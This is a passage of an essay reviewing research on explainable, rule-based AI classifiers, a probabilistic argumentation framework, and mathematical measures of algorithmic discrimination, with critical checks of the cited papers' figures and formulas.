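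A harder case is van Gogh's *Thatched Cottages in the Sunshine*, which ANYXI classifies as Post-Impressionist to degree 0.86 and Impressionist to degree 0.75. With a gap that small, ℓ-SHE would have given a second opinion. ANYXI doesn't, and the researchers leave warnings about borderline cases to future work. ANYXI's reasons include the painting's vivid colours, whereas GUAJE reaches the same style partly because the painting's vividness is *very low*.

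The two explanations can't both be right about the colours, although Costa and colleagues describe them as in agreement. The vividness printed for GUAJE is 0.031. ANYXI requires 0.12, so by its own rule the painting should get a degree of 0.91 for vividness, but the worked example has 1.00. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so an explanation that follows exactly from the numbers inside a program can still be false about the painting.

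### Formulas from a neural network

Dellunde and Costa have also worked with social services in Catalonia, where a mistake could do more harm than misclassifying a painting. These services assess the quality of life of people with intellectual disabilities using a questionnaire called the GENCAT scale. Its 69 questions cover eight dimensions: emotional, material and physical well-being, interpersonal relations, personal development, self-determination, social inclusion and rights.

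In *Neurosymbolic AI for Studying the Quality of Life's Dimensions of People*, Costa, Dellunde and Fraile-Parra (2024) studied how the dimensions of quality of life are related. They had records for 6,104 people, with answers supplied by practitioners, and divided the scores in each dimension into five levels from very low to very high. They obtained the rules from Logic Explained Networks instead of writing them by hand. These neural networks take yes-or-no statements that people can understand as inputs and produce a logical formula along with each result.

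To predict one dimension, a network received 35 statements, one for each level of the other seven dimensions. Training pushes such a network to rely on only a few of its inputs. For each person it classifies, those inputs form a short "and" formula. The formulas that come up most often, joined by "or", become the general explanation. One example is the formula for very low interpersonal relations:

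*Very low self-determination, and low personal development, and low material and emotional well-being, and medium social inclusion, and medium physical well-being.*

Its accuracy is 0.911, against an average of 0.775 for all 38 formulas. This is hard to interpret because Costa and colleagues don't report how many people are at each level. If only 9 per cent had very low interpersonal relations, and the accuracy counts everybody, a formula that was never true would also score 0.91. The formulas are also less readable than this example suggests, with about 16 variables on average and more than 25 for the "high" level.

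These explanations have a weaker guarantee than ℓ-SHE's. The general formula keeps only the most frequent reasons, so the network may classify someone in unusual circumstances for a reason that isn't in the formula.

A second study from 2024, with Diego Fraile-Parra as first author, used the same data to predict a person's overall quality of life. Costa and Dellunde, in *Neuro-Symbolic AI Approaches for the Study of the GENCAT Quality of Life*, a workshop paper from October 2025, give the formula for the lowest level. In words, overall quality of life is very low if

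- interpersonal relations are very low, or
- personal development is very low, or
- social inclusion is not high, and emotional well-being is very low, and interpersonal relations are very low, and emotional well-being is low.

The last line can never be true, because nobody's emotional well-being is at two levels at once. Even if it could be true, it would add nothing, because very low interpersonal relations are already enough under the first line. The formula therefore reduces to its first two lines. But Costa and Dellunde's English explanation treats low material well-being as a possible factor, and the formula doesn't mention material well-being, so either the formula or the explanation contains a mistake. Someone trained in logic could find the problem quickly, but a social worker who read only the English might look into somebody's housing for no reason.

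The same project produced a shorter questionnaire, with 23 questions instead of 69, because practitioners don't always have time for the full one. Costa and colleagues want to use their formulas to improve it, so a doubtful formula could affect which questions people are asked. They had no formula for very high levels of material well-being, personal development or rights, because the database has no such cases. They said their next step was to discuss with practitioners what the formulas mean, but the 2025 paper doesn't report the outcome.

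Practitioners did contribute their own rules to another part of the project, and these sometimes contradicted the rules that machine learning had found. Dellunde, Costa and a third colleague used belief merging to combine such views. In their example, four practitioners assess the same person. Two hold that the person's physical well-being and overall quality of life are both medium. A third holds that quality of life is low at best unless physical well-being is high, and the fourth sets the limit at medium. The merged result is that physical well-being is medium and quality of life is low or medium, which keeps the dissenting view as a possibility that an average would have hidden.

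### Arguments with probabilities

A single classifier gives reasons for its result, but a person who disputes the result will have reasons against it. Dellunde, Godo and Vidal, in *Probabilistic argumentation*, propose a way to compare the two when the rules on both sides have exceptions. Their example is a chicken with a fox nearby and babies in the nest. Each rule has a minimum probability:

- Birds fly: 0.85.
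- Chickens don't fly: 0.9.
- A chicken near a fox is scared: 0.8.
- A scared chicken flies: 0.6.
- A chicken with babies in the nest doesn't fly: 0.95.

An argument consists of some facts, some of these rules and a conclusion. Its probability is the lowest that the conclusion can have in any probability distribution that fits the facts and rules. The argument from the fox uses two rules, so the chicken flies with a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. (The paper prints 0.54, apparently by mistake.)

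Two arguments conflict if their conclusions can't both have the probabilities assigned to them. The more specific argument then defeats the other, whatever their probabilities. "Chickens don't fly" defeats "birds fly", and the argument from the fox defeats "chickens don't fly", even though its probability is only 0.48, compared with 0.9. If neither argument is more specific, the more probable one defeats the other. The argument from the babies in the nest (0.95) therefore defeats the argument from the fox (0.48), and the conclusion is that the chicken stays where it is.

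The method would suit appeals against decisions, though the paper doesn't discuss them. Suppose the social services refuse Rosa a night carer because people over eighty who have a care robot manage without one, with probability 0.8. Her daughter replies that people over eighty who have a care robot *and have fallen twice* need a night carer, with probability 0.6. The daughter's argument wins because it is more specific, even though its probability is lower. So she knows that an appeal needs relevant facts about Rosa that the original argument left out.

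The 0.48, however, depends on treating the chicken and the fox as certain facts before applying the rules. If the question is what proportion of chickens near foxes fly, the same two rules don't guarantee that any do, because the chickens that foxes scare could be exactly the ones that freeze. Dellunde and colleagues define both kinds of argument and show that they can reach different conclusions. An official who multiplies probabilities along a chain of general statistics may be relying on an unchecked assumption.

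The paper is a preliminary report. In it, an argument either defeats another or leaves it untouched, and its three authors suggest a version in which an attack only weakens its target. Their later paper, *On Probabilistic Logical Argumentation* (2021), studies whether the surviving arguments are consistent with one another. Both papers leave open where an office would get reliable probabilities for people like Rosa.

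### Rules and large models

Costa and colleagues want explainable systems because, without explanations, people trust results less, find it harder to hold anyone responsible and are more likely to overlook biased training data. These reasons apply at least as strongly to large language models, which the papers on paintings and quality of life don't discuss.

The method doesn't extend that far. ANYXI works because people chose twelve traits and three styles that differ in colour. Its designers say that a style without typical colours would need other traits, such as geometric shapes, and a new survey. Nobody chose the features inside a large language model, and Anthropic says on its interpretability page that nobody really knows how such models work internally. Jack Lindsey, of the company's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of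 a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team was moving away from that goal towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

Lindsey reported more success translating a model's internal activity into text. A technique Anthropic published in December 2025 trains language models to answer questions about their own activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. This method can handle almost any subject, whereas ANYXI has a vocabulary of twelve colour traits. But a trained network produces the translation, and nothing in the way it is built ensures that the translation matches the computation it describes. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

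Logical rules are most attractive when a decision depends on a few recorded facts, as it does with a questionnaire. If three rules can match a random forest on twelve numbers, an office that wants to use an opaque model on a form should at least have to show that the model does better than such rules. The 337 paintings are limited evidence for this conclusion, but anyone with the data from such a form could repeat the comparison.

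Rules help much less when the facts come from a conversation or a video. A program can count dark pixels, but it would probably need a large model to decide that Rosa "needs help at night" from what she tells her robot. Even if the rule that uses this fact were short, public and correct, her daughter could not check where the fact came from.

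## What formulas can and cannot say about discrimination

A decision about somebody like Rosa can also disadvantage a whole group, through a rule an official wrote or a pattern a program learned. *Cerrando una brecha* ("closing a gap"), by Dellunde, Pujol and Vitrià (2023), examines how far mathematics can identify such discrimination. The gap is between philosophy and machine learning, the field in which Oriol Pujol and Jordi Vitrià work at the Universitat de Barcelona. All three contributed equally, so the article presents their joint views.

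### A definition that leaves wrongness out

Their definition comes from *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Suppose a company hires Marc and rejects Laia. It discriminates against Laia, in relation to Marc, exactly when five conditions hold:

1. Laia is a woman and Marc is not, or the company believes so.
2. The company treats Laia worse than Marc.
3. It does this *because* of that difference.
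4. Women are a socially salient group, meaning that perceived membership of the group shapes how people treat one another across many settings.
5. Many acts of this type leave women worse off, or would do so if they were common, or the company acts from hostility to women or from a belief that they are inferior or that others should not mix with them.

The definition does not require discrimination to be wrong. Dellunde and colleagues prefer it because philosophers and computer scientists can then agree that a system discriminates before they argue about whether it should. Their example is proportional taxation, which puts richer people at a disadvantage but need not be wrong or unjust. This example only works if the rich count as a socially salient group, which is debatable. They contrast the definition with Benjamin Eidelson's, which ties discrimination to a lack of respect for persons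 and does not require a salient group.

As a consequence, a man can suffer discrimination against women if a clerk records him as female. Discrimination can also rest on accurate statistics. If the company rejects Laia because women her age do take more parental leave, it still treats her worse for belonging to that group. Philosophers call this statistical discrimination.

A 2021 survey of fairness in machine learning by Mehrabi and colleagues listed reaching a single definition of fairness as a challenge for the field. Dellunde and colleagues reply that the meanings of fairness and discrimination depend on context and historical moment, so mathematical formalism alone can't represent them. They also object to asking the humanities for a precise, universal definition that engineers can then code. They do give an "if and only if" definition of their own, but parts of it describe the surrounding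 society, such as whether women are a salient group and whether other companies reject them too. The company's database can't show either of these.

### From thermostats to trained systems

The article explains what is special about learned systems using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of understanding how a thing behaves. The physical stance uses the laws of nature, which are enough to explain an umbrella flying off in the wind. The design stance assumes that a thing, such as a clock or a word processor, does what somebody made it to do. The intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and a purpose. It suits people, companies and ant colonies, and can even be applied to a thermostat, by saying that it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer.

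A thermostat might discriminate against people who feel the cold more than its makers assumed. The beliefs and purpose we attribute to it can be fully restated as design decisions, so the remedy is a better design. Dellunde and colleagues view a hand-coded rule for awarding social benefits the same way. If the program treats claimants unfairly, either the rule is objectionable or the programmer coded it incorrectly.

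They hold that this reduction fails for a data-based system, because its standards are implicit in the data and the training. Nobody at Laia's company wrote "prefer men", but the preference could have entered in several ways. The examples may include too few women, or accurately record an unjust past. The training may optimise for something only loosely related to what the company wants, such as how long people stayed rather than how well they worked. The learning algorithm also relies on its own assumptions to generalise. Problems can also arise after training, for instance if a court sets the length of a sentence using a model that predicts reoffending, or if a recommender system learns from clicks that its own recommendations produced.

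The line is less sharp than this suggests. The choices of data, target and use are design decisions too, and a company can change them. ANYXI, the painting classifier, calculates its required levels from data, but anyone can read the resulting rules. It probably matters more whether people can find and dispute the standard a system applies.

Dellunde and colleagues also set conditions for using such a system legitimately. If the goal is legitimate, the use of AI depends on how accurate the predictions are, what discriminatory effects they might have, how well the system serves the goal and, sometimes, how transparent it is. They add a condition of prudence, that no workable solution based on classical algorithms exists. If three readable rules did as well on job applications as they did on paintings, this condition would exclude the random forest. How many AI systems it excludes depends on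 how much worse a classical program can perform and still count as "workable", which they don't specify. They do say that a full account of legitimacy should weigh the consequences of doing without AI.

They also separate prediction from decision. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of having a serious infectious disease. Machine-learning researchers often choose the more likely outcome, here "not infected", but that is right only if a missed infection and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed infection is nine times as bad, doctors should act whenever the probability of infection, p, is above 0.1, because 9 × p is then greater than 1 − p. Acting may just mean a second test, which makes false alarms easier to accept. One therefore has to know what happens after the prediction to judge whether a model's errors are acceptable.

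### Three measures and their conflict

The article uses a hiring example to explain three statistical measures of discrimination. P is the applicant's group, O = 1 means the system selects the applicant, and T = 1 means the applicant is actually qualified. The vertical bar means "given that".

- **Independence:** p(O=1 | P=a) = p(O=1 | P=b). The company hires the same share of men and women.
- **Sufficiency:** p(T=1 | O=1, P=a) = p(T=1 | O=1, P=b). The same share of the hired men and the hired women are qualified.
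- **Separation:** p(O=1 | T=1, P=a) = p(O=1 | T=1, P=b). The company hires the same share of the qualified men and the qualified women.

Sufficiency and separation also have stricter versions, which add the matching requirement for rejected or unqualified applicants.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men but only 25 of the women are qualified. Each of these hiring plans satisfies two of the measures and fails the other:

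| People hired | Share of those hired who are qualified | Share of the qualified who are hired | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 men, 50 women | men 80%, women 40% | men 80%, women 80% | Sufficiency |
| 25 men, 25 women | men 80%, women 80% | men 40%, women 80% | Separation |
| 50 men, 25 women | men 80%, women 80% | men 80%, women 80% | Independence |

In the first plan, the company hires 80 per cent of the qualified people in each group, which is 40 men and 20 women. To reach 50 of each, it must add 10 unqualified men and 30 unqualified women.

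No cleverer plan would satisfy all three, because in each group

share hired × share of the hired who are qualified = share of applicants who are qualified × share of the qualified who are hired

Both sides give the proportion of applicants who are qualified and get the job. If all three measures hold, three of these four shares are the same for men and women, so the remaining one, the share of applicants who are qualified, must be the same as well. (The only exception is a company that hires nobody who is qualified.)

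Dellunde and colleagues cite Alexandra Chouldechova for this result and call the three measures mutually exclusive, but they omit the condition that the groups must differ in how many of their members are qualified. If 50 of the women were qualified too, the company could satisfy all three measures by hiring 50 men and 50 women, including 40 qualified people from each group. They also conclude that anyone who cites these measures to show equal treatment demonstrably has an unequal impact, and vice versa, which is too strong without that condition.

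The measures also require different information. The company can check independence from its hiring records. It can check sufficiency only if it knows how its new employees performed, and separation only if it also knows how many of the people it rejected were qualified, which it seldom finds out.

The figures for who is qualified may be wrong. If managers have underrated women for years, some of the 75 "unqualified" women could do the job, and a company that relies on sufficiency or separation would repeat the managers' mistake. This fits the article's advice to use independence when the aim is to reverse a structural inequality, and sufficiency or separation when no structural bias exists. Real cases usually mix the two situations and may need several measures, which somebody has to choose deliberately, according to the priorities of the case.

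The article links independence to direct discrimination, which means treating people differently because of their group. It links the other two measures to indirect discrimination, in which a practice that looks neutral puts a group at a disadvantage. The first link seems wrong, because independence compares only results. A company that ranks men and women separately and hires the top 50 of each satisfies independence, even though it uses every applicant's sex. If it instead required everyone to be at least 180 centimetres tall, it would violate independence without ever learning anyone's sex, and such a requirement is a standard example of *indirect* discrimination.

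### Similar people and causes

Another approach follows Aristotle's principle of treating similar cases similarly. It raises a complaint about Laia and Marc if three inequalities hold:

d(Laia, Marc) < tolerance

p(O=1 | Marc) > p(O=0 | Marc)

p(O=1 | Laia) < p(O=0 | Laia)

So the distance d between their files is small, but the system favours hiring Marc and rejecting Laia. The distance is hard to choose, however. If a two-year career break counts as a large difference, Laia and Marc are no longer comparable and the complaint no longer holds. Dellunde and colleagues add that this approach also groups similar people together and loses some of what is individual about each person. Fixed cutoffs also give opposite results to similar applicants, such as the neighbours at 500 and 501 metres.

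None of these measures captures the "because" in Lippert-Rasmussen's definition. Causal measures come closer. The causal version of independence is

p(O=1 | Do(P=a)) = p(O=1 | Do(P=b))

Do(P=a) means intervening to set P to a for everybody, which is different from looking only at people who already have that value. Such an intervention may be impossible or unethical, but under certain conditions researchers can use a causal model to estimate its effect from existing records. They can also use causal models to address questions about one person, such as whether the company that rejected Laia would have hired her if she had been a man.

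In a causal model, Laia's sex might affect the decision directly, or indirectly through her career break. A link between sex and the decision can also be spurious, for example if the older applicants happen to include more men and the company wants experience. Dellunde and colleagues cite Drago Plecko and Elias Bareinboim, who use these distinctions to reconcile independence with sufficiency. The company first has to identify which attributes are business necessities. For a delivery job, it might defend asking for a driving licence but not for an unbroken career. It can then measure the effects that pass through each attribute and decide which of those effects to allow.

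Plecko and Bareinboim replace the original demand with a different one. The article describes this as effectively breaking the impossibility theorem, but the arithmetic for the 100 men and 100 women hasn't changed. People can still disagree about what counts as a necessity and whether the causal model is correct. Dellunde and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown causal inference to be feasible on a large scale.

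### What the measures miss

Some discrimination consists of many small acts that add up to serious harm. Laia might get slightly duller assignments than Marc, a little less praise and a later promotion, with no single difference large enough to register. Dellunde and colleagues hold that the measures can't detect this and that only qualitative methods can.

Group measures also tend to ignore differences in merit within a group. The plan that hires 50 women takes 30 unqualified ones and passes over 5 who are qualified. Next year's records will show women doing badly, and a system trained on those records may rate the next female applicants lower. The article calls a deliberate version of this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It also warns of "reverse tokenism", in which a company turns down a well-qualified man so that it can point to him when women complain about their rejections.

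Profiling raises a problem for the definition. A program may sort people into groups that have no name, such as those who shop after midnight on an old phone. Dellunde and colleagues fear that large technology companies could use such groups to discriminate without anyone noticing. But these shoppers are not a socially salient group, so under Lippert-Rasmussen's conditions a bank that refuses them loans does not discriminate against them as a group. Dellunde and colleagues accept that profiling reopens the question of which groups need protection, but they don't return to the definition to answer it.

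For a loan, the applicant's salary is a legitimate feature and gender is a protected one, while the number of lifts in the applicant's building seems arbitrary. The article leaves open when it is ethical to use an arbitrary feature. The number of lifts may also be less arbitrary than it seems, because wheelchair users need a lift if they live above the ground floor. A model that uses this number could therefore pick up information about disability even if disability is not one of its inputs.

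Two years later, in *Cinco formas de discriminación algorítmica*, Cervera and Obiol Anaya (2025) distinguished five forms of algorithmic discrimination. They warned that the spread of automation in areas like health care, education, credit and policing can produce more complex patterns of discrimination. Their approach is consistent with the doubt that one formula could cover every form.

### Asking the people affected

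All the group measures compare one group with another. If a company builds a system only for people with Down syndrome, there is no second group to compare them with, and the system could still pursue goals they would never have chosen.

In *A social approach to artificial intelligence systems for people with Down syndrome*, Dellunde i Clavé and Moyà-Köhler (2025) reviewed 47 peer-reviewed studies from 2014 to 2024, selected from four major databases. They followed the PRISMA 2020 guidelines for reporting how studies are found and chosen. Their review is qualitative, so they looked for patterns in the research and did not estimate how well the systems work.

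The systems were mainly for education, communication, emotional regulation, mobility and employment, and most used deep learning or intelligent robots. Few had reached everyday use. Participatory design, in which the people who will use a system help decide what it does and how, was uncommon. Its absence matters a lot in areas such as emotional regulation, because somebody has to decide which emotions need regulating.

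Dellunde i Clavé and Moyà-Köhler call for more participatory, rights-based approaches, so that the technology supports autonomy and inclusion. *Rights-based* refers to the view of disability in the social and human-rights models. *Disability and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* explains that these models locate disability in the barriers society creates and require respect for everyone's dignity and rights. On that view, a program that helps an employer write clearer instructions could be as useful as a robot that trains the employee.

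Other reviews suggest what participation has meant in practice. Cibrian, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Voice User Interfaces Supporting Individuals with Down Syndrome*, found that researchers often worked with small samples but were keen to include people with Down syndrome in *evaluating* the interfaces. By that stage, designers have already made many of the important choices. *Emerging digital technologies to improve health outcomes in people with intellectual disability* includes an app that translates hard-to-understand speech. Caregivers of children and young people with Down syndrome rated it highly. Caregivers can judge whether the app is easy to use, but the children and young people are better placed to know whether it conveys what they meant. Dellunde's quality-of-life studies with Costa have a similar weakness, because practitioners supplied the answers.

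People can disagree about who is in charge of a participatory process. In *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) raise questions about the role of researchers and their partnership with communities.

AppPhil, a project on value-based app design, had planned to involve the people who used uHelp. RecerCaixa awarded it 86,283 euros in its 2017 call and listed Dellunde and Osman together, which supports the view that they shared the leadership. The project's clearest result is theoretical, a definition of alignment between norms and values by Sierra and colleagues, who credit AppPhil and two other projects with supporting the work. Dellunde did not co-write their paper.

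They tested the definition on the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. A program sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds under different tax norms. For a player who strongly supports equality, incremental taxation was the best-aligned norm whenever one of the players always made the same move. If both moved at random, the outcome was already equal and no norm was clearly better aligned than the others.

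The same paper uses equality between men and women as an example of a value, and connects it with facts such as equal salaries and equal parental leave. But Sierra and colleagues leave for later how to measure the degree to which a situation has these properties and how to turn that measurement into a preference. A company applying the definition to Laia's case would have to work out both methods, and would face the same choices as with the fairness measures.

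The app outlived the project. Osman, Rosell and colleagues (2023), in *uHelp*, distinguish it from other apps for finding volunteers, such as Facebook's Community Help. CSIC's *uHelp* (2024), a leaflet offering the software for licensing, lists people with chronic illnesses, single-parent families and older people among its possible users. The app searches for volunteers who meet the asker's requirements for trust and friendship. This feature could have kept strangers from learning that Pere was ill, though it is unclear whether it came from AppPhil's analysis of values.
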